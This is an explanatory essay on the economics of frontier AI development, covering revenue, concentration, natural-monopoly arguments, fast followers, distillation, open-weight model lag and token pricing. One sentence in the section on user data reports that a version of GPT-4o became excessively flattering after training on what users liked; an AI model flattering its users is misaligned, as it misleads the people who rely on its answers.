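# Competition among frontier AI developers: a market for customers or a contest for control of compute and standards

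## The companies, what they sell, and two ways to describe their rivalry

A frontier developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable available. In December 2026 three American companies lead: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it; and Google, which makes Gemini. SpaceX has owned the Grok models since it merged with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in February 2026, and Meta, the owner of Facebook, makes the Llama models. In China, ByteDance, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax sell capable models at much lower prices.

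Some people see the rivalry between these companies as a market, in which the reward is profit from sales. Others see it as a contest for a position, such as control of computing power or technical standards, that would be worth more than those profits. The choice matters for policy because governments have long experience supervising markets, whereas a contest between companies backed by states raises questions closer to those of arms control.

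### What a developer makes and sells

Training a model and running it have separate costs. In training, a developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and changes those numbers until the model performs well. The developer pays for this before the first sale. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference, and each request adds to its cost.

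Developers charge customers for both the tokens that go into a model and those that come out. A token is a word or part of a word. At a hypothetical price of $3 per million tokens, a request of 2,000 tokens would cost 0.6 cents. Google's models handle about 32 billion tokens a minute for outside software, according to KultureGeek's *Alphabet : des résultats record au troisième trimestre 2026* (2026).

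Outside software reaches the model through an application programming interface, or API. The customer's program sends text to the developer's servers and receives the answer, but never a copy of the model. Businesses mostly buy access this way. Individuals more often pay a fixed monthly subscription for an app such as ChatGPT. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers in the autumn of 2026, or 8.5% of its weekly users.

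The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can download and run it without paying per token. The developer can still earn money from the model because most customers lack the hardware. Moonshot, for example, sells subscriptions and runs its Kimi models for clients on its own servers. A company that commercially hosts Moonshot's largest model, Kimi K3, also needs a separate agreement with Moonshot once its revenue passes $20 million in twelve months, according to NDTV Profit's *China AI Star Moonshot Eyes $2 Billion Annualized Sales In 2026* (2026). Moonshot was seeking a 30% share of revenue from Microsoft, Amazon and Google under those terms.

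Models sit in the middle of a longer supply chain. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design the specialised chips. Cloud companies install the chips in data centres and rent out the capacity. Developers use that capacity to train and run models, which people then use through applications ranging from ChatGPT to a bank's help desk. The chips, data centres and power are together called compute. Compute and infrastructure accounted for $18.8 billion of Anthropic's $34.5 billion in operating costs in the first nine months of 2026, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026).

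The companies cover different parts of this chain. Google has its own chips, cloud, models and applications. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, counts this as Google's main advantage. Anthropic makes models and applications but gets its compute from other companies, including Google.

### Owners, income and revenue

The table gives quarterly revenue. The American companies' figures are for the third quarter of 2026. The Chinese companies' figures are their annualised revenue in mid-2026 divided by four.

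| Developer | Ownership | Main source of income | Revenue per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Listed since November 2026; founders and a trust hold control | Usage fees, mostly from businesses | $17.0bn |
| OpenAI | Private; a nonprofit foundation holds control | Business sales and ChatGPT subscriptions | $10.0bn |
| Google | Part of Alphabet, a listed company | Advertising, then cloud services | $127.6bn for all of Alphabet; no separate figure for Gemini |
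| SpaceX/xAI | Listed since June 2026 | In AI, rental of data-centre capacity | $7.6bn for the AI segment |
| Meta | Listed | Advertising | No separate figure for AI models |
| ByteDance | Private | Advertising | About $1.0bn from AI |
| Alibaba | Listed | Online retail and cloud services | About $0.6bn from AI |
| Z.ai, Moonshot, MiniMax, DeepSeek | Z.ai and MiniMax listed; the other two preparing to list | Subscriptions and paid access to models | About $0.4bn, $0.25bn, $0.2bn and $0.1bn |

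These figures vary in reliability. Anthropic's comes from a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) summarises. OpenAI has published no comparable accounts, and Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* relies on documents the company showed to investors. The Chinese figures are mostly estimates by Rhodium Group, an American research firm, reported in China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026). Together, the six Chinese developers earn roughly a tenth of what Anthropic and OpenAI earn.

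Anthropic and OpenAI also count sales differently. Both sell partly through cloud companies, which bill the customer and keep a fee. Anthropic books the whole sale as revenue, while OpenAI books only its own share of some such sales, as the Russian technology site iXBT explains in *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's fees to cloud companies and other sales partners rose by $2.7 billion, about a sixth of its total revenue of $16.3 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). If Anthropic had deducted fees at the same rate in the third quarter, its revenue would have been nearer $14 billion than $17 billion. This rough correction reduces its lead over OpenAI from $7 billion to about $4 billion.

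Many published comparisons instead use a run rate, which is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. For a fast-growing company, this is much higher than the revenue received so far. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is $40 billion, but the company told investors that it ended September at an annual rate of roughly $50 billion, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter*. The gap is larger for Z.ai. Fortune (2026) puts its 2025 revenue at $106 million, and its run rate reached $1.6 billion in August 2026. DeepSeek's run rate may have doubled to $1 billion within about a month of Rhodium's estimate, according to *What does DeepSeek's doubling annualized revenue mean for China's AI commercialization?* in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

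Google and SpaceX are harder still to place. Advertising brought in $82.0 billion of Alphabet's $127.6 billion in revenue and cloud services $30.7 billion, according to ABC Color's *Alphabet gana 200.855 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026). Some of the cloud income comes from Gemini and some from renting chips to other developers, and Google also puts Gemini into products that people already pay for. SpaceX's AI segment includes models, applications and data centres, and the company earns much of its AI revenue renting capacity to Anthropic, Google and a smaller developer, Reflection AI, according to Nairametrics' *SpaceX revenue jumps 161% to $14.58 billion* (2026). Adding up the last column of the table would therefore count some money twice, first when a customer pays Anthropic and again when Anthropic pays SpaceX.

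The companies have been converging in what they sell. Anthropic has always leaned towards business customers. In 2025 it took in about $3.8 billion in usage fees and $789 million in subscriptions, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). OpenAI built its business on consumer subscriptions, but businesses supplied 40% of its revenue in March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round*, and more than half by November, according to its president. It has also sold advertising in ChatGPT since February.

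Ownership matters to the larger question because market economics usually assumes that whoever controls a company wants profit. That assumption is less certain than usual at the two specialist American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board, and the seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. The law under which Anthropic is incorporated also requires it to weigh a stated public purpose against its shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI is controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, whose interest in the company was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). These arrangements allow aims other than profit but do not prove that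 the companies pursue them, and both companies need investors who expect a return.

### Measuring concentration

Economists often summarise the structure of a market with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI. It is the sum of the squared market shares, in percent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If three firms hold 50%, 30% and 20% of sales, the index is 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. If the two smaller firms merge, it rises to 2,500 + 2,500 = 5,000. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. US competition agencies call a market above 1,800 highly concentrated. Any market of three firms exceeds that threshold, since even three equal shares give 3,333.

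The index can be applied to each link in the chain. A 2026 policy brief from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, cites an estimate that Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, in 2023. That share alone contributes 8,100 points. The brief also puts the three largest cloud companies at 74% of their market in the same year, which implies an HHI of at least 1,825 however the three divided it. A revenue-based figure for models can't be calculated while Google's income from Gemini remains unknown. The result would also depend on which developers the analyst included. The OECD counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, but only eight offered the best performance available at some price.

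The HHI measures how sales are divided among companies at one moment, so a high value does not show which description of the rivalry is right. Companies can compete hard on price even if there are only three of them, and could compete for strategic position even if there are a dozen.

### The market framing and the contest framing

In the market framing, developers compete for customers and profit from sales. A rival's better model hurts a developer only by drawing away customers or forcing down prices. A company in third place can do well if its revenue exceeds its costs.

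In the contest framing, developers and the states behind them compete for a position whose value depends on rank and exceeds the profit from sales. In this view, a rival's better model does harm even if no customer switches to it, because it lowers the others' chance of finishing first. The supposed prize may be military advantage, the power to set rules that others must follow, or a lead that widens because AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) uses this language about states. It imagines the world of 2035 and contrasts a "winning" future with a "game over" one for the United States and its partners.

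A simple expression separates the two. Let π be a developer's profit from sales after all costs, W the value of finishing first over and above that profit, and p the chance of finishing first. The developer's expected return is then

π + p × W

Under the market framing, W is zero or too small to change decisions, while under the contest framing it is larger than π. Suppose a developer can spend an extra $10 billion on training, which will bring in $4 billion from customers and raise its chance of finishing first by five percentage points. In a market it should decline, since π falls by $6 billion. If W is $200 billion, the same spending raises the expected prize by $10 billion, leaving the developer $4 billion ahead. Both W and p are beliefs about the future, though, and an outsider who sees only the spending cannot tell whether a company values first place or is just optimistic about sales.

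Falling prices are the easiest thing for the market framing to explain. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. Over about three years, the number of developers offering the best performance for the price rose from two to eight, and a developer typically stayed among them for only a few months. Markets behave this way when customers can choose. OpenAI's price cuts in 2026, which Jin describes as an effort to gain market share, fit the same pattern. The contest framing can also account for low prices, but only with an extra assumption, for instance that developers use them to gather users and data before the decisive stage.

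A government block on a model supports the contest framing only if it aims to keep a capability from rivals. A state that stops a domestic company from selling a finished model gives up exports and tax revenue, which makes little sense if only sales are at stake, but does make sense if the state cares more about who has the capability than about who pays for it. A block based on the harm a model could do to the public is ordinary product safety, like keeping dangerous medicines off the market.

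### Foreclosure, a third possibility

Ordinary market economics explains many struggles over chips, data centres or standards as foreclosure, though people often take any such struggle as a sign of a contest. In foreclosure, a firm uses its control over an input or a sales channel to deny rivals access or worsen their terms. The firm may want only monopoly profit.

A cloud company with its own AI model might earn $2 billion a year in profit by renting chips to a rival developer. If the rival's exit would bring the cloud company an extra $5 billion a year in profit from its own model, refusing to rent would leave it $3 billion a year better off. This refusal, a form of foreclosure, is profitable without any prize beyond sales, so in the expression above it raises π and leaves W at zero. The OECD lists foreclosure among the risks at nearly every link of the chain, from preferential access to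 chips to exclusive deals for data. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that the cloud companies it depends on could favour their own models.

The two motives can lead to different decisions when the rival offers a high price for the chips. If it offers $6 billion a year, a company that wants monopoly profit will accept, since refusing would gain it only $5 billion. A company that values first place for its own sake may still refuse. The motives also call for different remedies. Competition authorities can order a monopolist to supply its rivals on fair terms, but if the bottleneck confers military or political power, a government may want to prevent equal access for every buyer.

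It can be hard to infer a company's motives from its conduct, as SpaceX shows. It rents scarce data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, whose models compete with Grok. This looks like the conduct of a company in a market, but a company in a contest could sensibly have made the same deal. Grok has trailed those rivals, so SpaceX may have given up little chance of finishing first by renting to them.

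## Training costs, fast followers and the natural monopoly question

Foreclosure requires a company that sets out to exclude its rivals, but a market can also end up with one supplier because one company can serve everybody more cheaply than two. Economists call this a natural monopoly. If AI models are a natural monopoly, developers have a commercial reason to compete to become the sole supplier, since that company would earn a monopolist's profit. As with foreclosure, that profit counts towards π and not W.

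### How a fixed cost favours a single supplier

Let C(Q) be the cost of producing a quantity Q. A market is a natural monopoly if, however the quantity that customers want is split into Q₁ and Q₂,

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

A cost function is subadditive when one company can supply the whole market for less than two or more companies could. Suppose that training a model costs $2 billion, that each answer then costs one cent to produce, and that customers want 400 billion answers a year. One company can supply them for $6 billion, or 1.5 cents an answer. Two companies that share the customers must each train a model, which raises the total to $8 billion, or 2 cents an answer.

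The two companies may also struggle to survive. If their answers are equally good, each can win the other's customers by charging slightly less, and the price falls towards one cent. Neither then earns back its $2 billion. Eventually one leaves, and the survivor can raise its price. Companies avoid this if their products differ, or if one is ahead for long enough to recover its costs.

The second company always adds $2 billion in this example, but that matters less in a larger market. If customers want ten times as many answers, one company spends $42 billion and two spend a total of $44 billion, a difference of about 5%. One company can still serve the market for less than two, but few governments would regulate an industry to save 5%. McNish (2026) argues that legal scholars have made natural monopoly into a "unicorn" that exists only in theory, and proposes a five-part test for deciding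 which services to regulate as natural monopolies.

### The case for concentration

Korinek and Vipra argue in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) that AI developers benefit from economies of scale, because they pay a large fixed cost to train a general model, a smaller one to adapt it to each use, and relatively little for each answer. The same model can also edit text, check code and plan holidays, which creates economies of scope by spreading the training cost over many industries.

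Compute, talent and data also favor established developers. Over 15 years, developers increased the compute used to train leading models about fourfold a year, and their spending on it about threefold a year. Researchers like to work where there is plenty of compute and other good researchers, so a newcomer has to pay extra to attract them. Free data is also getting scarcer. Korinek and Vipra cite a finding that 79% of American news sites blocked OpenAI's web crawler.

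Rising fixed costs reduce the number of developers that a market can support. If customers pay $12 billion a year above running costs, and staying at the frontier costs each developer $2 billion a year, the market can support six developers. If that cost triples while customers pay the same amount, it can support two. Korinek and Vipra call this a "growing force towards natural monopoly". They add that the market may grow as fast as costs, and leave open which will grow faster.

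So far the market seems to have grown fast enough to keep up with training costs. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $18 billion in 2025 and $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, which is roughly six times the annual rate. That is well above the historical growth in training spending, although revenue is not margin and the companies' recent spending may have grown faster than the old trend. The history of xAI is less encouraging for newcomers. Its Grok model reached the top three within 17 months of the company's founding, which Korinek and Vipra took as a sign that anyone with enough money could enter. Two years later, despite xAI's spending, Grok trails the leaders.

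Another argument for concentration is based on user data. The law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argue in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* that the first popular application collects fresh data from its customers before anyone else can. The developer uses the data to improve the model, which attracts more customers, who supply more data. They expect only one or a few general models to survive for each class of use, such as text or images. They want governments to set rules early, because entrenched companies will also gain the political influence to resist regulation.

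### Why following is cheaper than leading

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that training costs, though large, are small relative to the market. They put GPT-5's training at perhaps $1 billion, a year of running ChatGPT at around $5 billion, and OpenAI's 2025 revenue at more than $13 billion. On those figures, a second, identical developer would raise the industry's costs by a sixth, from $6 billion to $7 billion.

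The $1 billion figure probably understates the fixed cost. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, reports in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that developers spend most of their compute on experiments. If experiments and other research brought the fixed cost to $5 billion, a second developer would raise total costs by half.

Goldstein and Salib's main argument is that even if leading is expensive, a developer can match the leader six months later at a fraction of the cost. They give two reasons. First, better methods halve the cost of training a model of given ability about every eight months. Second, performance rises slowly with compute, following a power law, so a developer with much less compute ends up only slightly behind. For example, if a model's error rate is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, a developer with a tenth of the compute has an error rate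 only 12% higher.

Halving training costs every eight months is not enough to make following cheap. After six months, a training run that cost the leader $1 billion would still cost about $600 million. Goldstein and Salib's main example is DeepSeek's V3, which appeared 21 months after GPT-4, performed much better, and cost about $5 million to train, compared with more than $100 million for GPT-4. The halving rate would have brought the cost down to about $16 million. The $5 million also excludes the research that came before the final run. Goldstein and Salib respond that OpenAI's figure excludes this research too, and that anyone can now build a model like V3 for about $5 million, though this second point depends on DeepSeek having published its methods.

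A more recent pair of models shows the same pattern. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch AI's general index of capability, against 150 for GPT-5. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used about an eleventh of the compute. At the usual rate of improvement, better methods would have cut the compute needed by roughly 40% over that period, not 90%. Part of the difference may be error, since Epoch marks its figure for GPT-5 as speculative. The leaders themselves are an obvious possible source of the rest.

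### How much followers depend on leaders

Epoch AI considers how a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute might keep up. It could invent better methods, but the richer developers can run more experiments and pay researchers more. It could also copy the leaders' methods. After OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, several developers produced similar models within months, some with several times less compute. But MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not eliminated their research costs.

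The third way is distillation, in which the follower sends a leading model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. According to Epoch's analysis, this can probably cut the compute needed several times over, but the evidence is patchy and distillation is unlikely to close a tenfold gap. Distilled models can also do well on popular tests but worse on other tasks, especially those that need a lot of factual knowledge. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens this way, though about 4 billion are enough to distil a reasoning model such as DeepSeek's R1.

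So following seems cheap partly because somebody else is leading. This weakens Goldstein and Salib's argument but does not overturn it. Followers can keep leaders from charging high prices for long, which is what matters most to customers. But their existence does not show that the frontier itself can support many companies. Leaders also have some control over how easy they are to follow. Most developers stopped publishing their methods freely after ChatGPT appeared, as Korinek and Vipra note, and they can also limit who uses their best models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* predicts that enforcement will make large-scale distillation slower and more expensive, but will not end it.

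### How far behind the followers are

Researchers usually measure the followers' delay with open-weight models. They take an open model's score on a test and calculate how much earlier a closed model reached it. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 152 on Epoch's index when Moonshot released it in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score in November 2025, at least five months earlier.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several estimates of this kind. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, adds another for cybersecurity.

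| Published | What the estimate compares | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | General capability since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

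The lag depends on the skill. A general index averages many tests, including some that followers have prepared for, while cybersecurity and visual reasoning are narrower. The two cybersecurity estimates also use different tests and models. AISI's evaluation included 70 short tasks. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched a Claude model released four months earlier on those tasks, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Epoch tested the later GLM-5.3 on its own index.

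The measured lag also depends on whether developers can see the test questions in advance. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds that open models lag by four to six months where the questions are public and by eight to ten months where they are private. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, so private tests are probably a better guide to how a model will do on a customer's own problems.

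Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones also depend on the period measured. *What comes next with open models*, from AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, puts the lag at 6 to 18 months over the whole history of open models, which includes years when they were much further behind. On a combined score in SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up*, Meta's Llama 2 reached 40 against 76 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, while DeepSeek's V3 later came within two points of GPT-4o.

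These numbers are all rough. Epoch's uncertainty range for a single model is often about ten points wide, which is more than the average gap of eight points that Epoch converts to a four-month lag. For customers with ordinary work, three or four months is a reasonable estimate of the lag. For specialised work, it may be twice as long or more, which gives a leader more time to charge a high price.

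### Whether user data still matters

Goldstein and Salib also reject the argument from user data. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems many times and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Engineers build the environments for this, such as sets of mathematics problems with checkable answers. The quality of those environments matters more than the number of users, and too much training on what users like can do harm, as OpenAI found when a version of GPT-4o became excessively flattering.

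Others doubted the feedback loop even before this change. Korinek and Vipra thought user data was not the main source of improvement, and cited economist Joshua Gans's result that a lagging firm can catch up if each extra batch of data brings a small enough improvement. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry* (2026) likewise calls regulators' worries about data overstated and warns that early intervention could harm innovation.

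*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion using a mathematical model of the industry. In the model, the industry moves towards natural monopoly when a ratio passes a certain threshold. The ratio is roughly how strongly an AI model's use feeds back into its quality, divided by how quickly data loses its value. The paper argues that human feedback and synthetic data, meaning training data that AI models produce, are pushing the ratio up. But a developer can make synthetic data with its own compute, without any customers. If synthetic data accounts for most of the rise, the advantage comes from having compute rather than users.

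Built environments also weaken the link between customers and quality, but a developer has to pay engineers to build them before it sells anything, which adds to the fixed cost. Goldstein and Salib's point therefore removes one reason for concentration and slightly strengthens another.

User data could also become important again. Goldstein and Salib imagine a model that learns an electrician's job by watching video and directing a person's hands, though they doubt that this would count as user data in the usual sense. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), Lambert sees a chance for closed developers to pull ahead by applying reinforcement learning directly to users' feedback. This is still a forecast. Open models trail closed ones by only a short time, even though their developers often cannot see how people use them, which suggests that the feedback loop between usage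 and model quality has been weak so far.

### Inference capacity as a second fixed cost

Besides training, a large developer has to pay in advance for enough chips and data centres to answer its customers. Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave the markets for chips and data centres out of their essay. Narechania and Sitaraman point out that although one answer is cheap, millions of them require a substantial investment. Besanson and Celani (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, go further and see control of inference, as well as of training, as the main competitive risk of the next phase. *Dream machine* (2026) counts data centres, chips and energy contracts among the fixed costs that push the market towards natural monopoly.

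Since late 2025, Anthropic has committed to pay at least $417 billion for chips and servers, according to TechCentral.ie. That is nearly 13 years of sales at its pace in the first half of 2026. Anthropic owes this money even if it loses customers.

Inference costs are less subadditive than training costs because most of them grow with use. Once a developer has trained a model, it can copy the weights onto any number of chips without repeating the training. But to serve twice as many customers, it needs roughly twice as many chips, so two companies with one data centre each may spend about as much on inference as one company with two. Larger providers do save something by pooling customers whose busy hours differ, which leaves fewer chips idle.

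Inference capacity is better described as a barrier to entry. A newcomer must find chips before it has customers, or rent them from a cloud company that may sell a competing model. The danger is therefore foreclosure more than natural monopoly. A formal companion paper, also called *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), models this foreclosure. It assumes a single dominant provider, though it acknowledges that the market had three large ones in April 2026.

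### Earning back a model in six months

If followers are never far behind, a leader has to recover most of its development costs quickly. Let F be the cost of developing a model, R its monthly revenue and T the number of months it leads. If the model earns nothing above its running costs once the lead is over, the share of revenue it must keep as margin is

m = F / (R × T)

A model that costs $5 billion to develop, brings in $2 billion a month and leads for six months needs a margin of 5/12, or 42%, to recover that cost before its lead ends. The developer must charge a dollar for answers that cost 58 cents to produce. If followers catch up in three months, the required margin rises to 83%, and the price must be six times the running cost. Sales after the lead ends would lower both figures.

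More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to TechCentral.ie's report on the company's prospectus. With quarterly revenue of $17.0 billion, that is at least $13.6 billion, or about $27 billion over half a year at the same rate. Each $1 billion of development cost is about 3.7% of that half-year revenue, so a set of models that cost $10 billion to develop would need a margin of about 37% to recover that cost over the half-year.

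Anthropic replaces its own models often, and many customers move to the newest Claude, so the 80% figure doesn't mean that a model becomes worthless after six months. A monopolist that released new models at the same pace could report the same figure. But it does show that Anthropic has to keep developing new models to keep its present business, which makes research look more like a regular running cost than a one-time entry fee.

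So far those sales have nearly paid for the research. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's revenue of about $33 billion fell slightly short of its operating costs, which include work on future models. Customers also still pay more for the leading developers' models. On Vercel, a platform that routes requests to different models, open models processed more than half of the text in August 2026, but Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the spending.

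Whether this lasts depends on how different the models remain. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that "the degree of differentiation among advanced AI models may narrow". But Goldstein and Salib expect lasting differences, with some customers preferring Claude for code and others ChatGPT for mathematics, and see this as another reason no single company will take the whole market. If models do become more similar, customers would benefit at first as token prices fell towards running costs. Developers would then find it harder to recover their training costs, and some might leave the market.

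### Regulating early or waiting

Goldstein and Salib argue that some market power at the frontier may be useful. They draw on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, whose work suggests that companies innovate most when they face enough competition to keep them working but can still profit from success. Patents rest on the same idea. In AI, the leader would charge high prices for a few months, which would reward its research, and followers would then bring prices down. Goldstein and Salib think the current number of developers may be close to ideal, and that the best policy for now may be to do nothing, even if AI turns out to be a natural monopoly.

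Nobody has measured where that ideal point lies. A four-month lead might be long enough for a developer with $50 billion in sales but far too short for one with $5 billion. The argument also treats faster progress as a benefit. Goldstein and Salib say they are sympathetic to concerns that advanced AI could threaten humanity, but they set those concerns aside as separate from market power. If developers are in a contest for control of compute and standards, the two are hard to separate, because the same reward motivates them both to do research and to race each other.

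Narechania and Sitaraman favour the tools that governments use for railways and electricity. These include rules against discriminating between customers, limits on owning businesses at several levels of the supply chain, regulated prices and publicly owned alternatives. Goldstein and Salib object most strongly to regulated prices and quality standards, because a regulator would have to decide what a good model is and what it should cost when leading researchers disagree about how to build the next one.

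That objection is strong against price controls but much weaker against a rule that a cloud company must serve rival developers on equal terms, because a regulator can apply such a rule without predicting how the technology will develop. The rule also covers the part of the supply chain where fast followers do least to increase competition, since a follower that has copied a model still needs chips to run it.

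## Prices, market shares and customers' readiness to switch

A developer with a few months' lead can earn back its training costs only if customers pay extra for the better model and stay when a cheaper one becomes good enough. Price and market-share data from 2025 and 2026 show how customers behave, but the findings depend heavily on what the researcher counts.

### How developers charge for tokens

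Developers charge different rates for different kinds of token. Output costs more than input because the model writes one token at a time but can process the whole input in a single pass. Reasoning models write intermediate steps before they answer, and customers pay for these reasoning tokens too. Cached tokens are input that the developer has processed before, such as long instructions that a program repeats in every request. They cost less because the developer can reuse the earlier work.

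GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest of three models that OpenAI released in July 2026, costs $0.20 per million input tokens, $1.20 per million output tokens and $0.02 per million cached tokens, according to OpenRouter's *GPT-5.6 Luna*. OpenRouter is a marketplace that gives software makers access to more than 400 models through one account. Suppose a help-desk program sends Luna 10,000 tokens, 8,000 of them cached, and the model generates 2,000 reasoning tokens and a 500-token answer. If reasoning costs the same as other output, the input costs 0.056 cents and the output costs 0.3 cents, with reasoning making up about two-thirds of the total.

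According to OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6*, the company offers a fast mode for Sol, its most capable GPT-5.6 model, that runs up to 2.5 times faster at twice the price.

### Three prices that can move apart

The price per token is the figure on a developer's price list. The quality-adjusted price is the price of a fixed level of performance. It falls when a new model matches an older one for less money, even if no developer changes a list price. The cost of a finished task depends on the price per token and the number of tokens used.

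The cost of a task can rise while the other two prices fall. An AI agent works through a job in many steps, often rereading its instructions and earlier results at each one. On OpenRouter, agents' requests use roughly fifteen times as many tokens as people's, according to *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026). If the price per token falls by 80% and a company replaces an ordinary request with one that uses fifteen times as many tokens, it pays three times as much. The request may still be better value, because the agent may do much more work.

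The OECD's quality-adjusted index of AI prices per token has fallen by nearly 80% since January 2024. Prices fell in every segment, including coding and agents. But the OECD warns that the effective cost of using AI may be rising, because agents use many more tokens per task.

### What customers bought in 2025

The fullest study of how businesses buy models is *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* by Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025). It uses OpenRouter data on prices from July 2023 onward and on usage throughout 2025, as well as company-level records from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, for July 2023 to June 2025. It compares quality using an index that combines eight tests of a model's knowledge, reasoning and coding. Three of the four economists, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, published a version under the same title in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026. That version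 uses only the OpenRouter data and reports the same main findings on prices.

The lowest price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years. In *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, asator quotes three causes from the journal version: developers reach the same quality with smaller models, hardware and serving software have improved, and competition pushes prices down. The OECD reports a fall of only 80%, partly because its index covers language models as a whole, not just the cheapest model at one level of quality. Its comparison also begins after most of the steep fall in prices between mid-2023 and early 2024.

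In 2025, OpenRouter's customers benefited mainly from better models rather than lower prices. The average price they paid stayed close to $1 per million input tokens and between $2 and $4 per million output tokens, while the quality score of the median token they bought rose from 0.30 to 0.44. At the end of the year, the top model scored above 0.7, but 90% of tokens came from models that scored about 0.6 or less. Programmers chose the most capable models on average, while people who wanted translations chose much weaker ones and paid $0.17 per million input tokens.

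Open models cost about 90% less than closed models with the same test score, or 87% less after Demirer and colleagues adjust for differences in age, developer and the length of text a model can handle. But open models supplied only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in both January and December 2025, though their share was higher in between. The test scores may miss something that customers value. Customers may also worry about privacy or support, or prefer a familiar brand.

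More than 20 companies competed to host some open models, and these hosts changed their prices often. Weighted by use, prices changed in 10.5% of weeks for open models and 0.9% of weeks for closed ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually kept a model at its launch price, then released the next version at a similar price.

### Turnover among the leaders

The ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 handled about 60% of its tokens, and none of them had existed in February. The leading company also changed. Anthropic's share peaked at 50% early in the year, and Google's rose to just above 40% by midyear. In late August xAI took a large share with Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap coding model that one popular coding app offered for free.

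These changes overstate how many customers left one company for another. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of OpenAI's and Google's main models hardly fell. Grok Code Fast 1 didn't visibly reduce use of other leading models either. Its share rose because total use grew, perhaps with work that customers would not have paid to run on another model.

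In *Demand for LLMs*, an earlier study of the same marketplace, Fradkin (2025) infers that a developer can charge a premium without having the best model, because customers have different tastes and uses. If models differed only in quality, a developer that fell behind would lose its customers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost more than twice as much per input token as Gemini 2.5 Pro and scored lower on a prominent coding test, yet it remained more popular in the spring of 2025.

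### Estimates of price elasticity

Economists measure customers' response to price with the elasticity of demand. If a price changes from P₀ to P₁ and the quantity sold changes from Q₀ to Q₁, the elasticity is

E = −ln(Q₁/Q₀) / ln(P₁/P₀)

A price cut raises revenue if the price elasticity of demand, E, is greater than 1 and lowers it if E is less than 1. More efficient models could increase total spending on computing if people use them much more as a result, an effect known as the Jevons paradox.

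Demirer and colleagues estimate elasticities of 1.08 and 1.11 by comparing companies that host the same open model, which holds model quality constant. The estimates have a standard error of about 0.2, so the true value could be above or below 1. They also partly reflect OpenRouter's routing rules, because its software automatically sends many requests to cheaper hosts. A customer who changes host still uses the same model, so total demand must respond less to price than demand for one host does. The economists conclude that lower prices probably do not increase total spending in the short run, but allow that the effect could be larger over several years, as companies find new uses.

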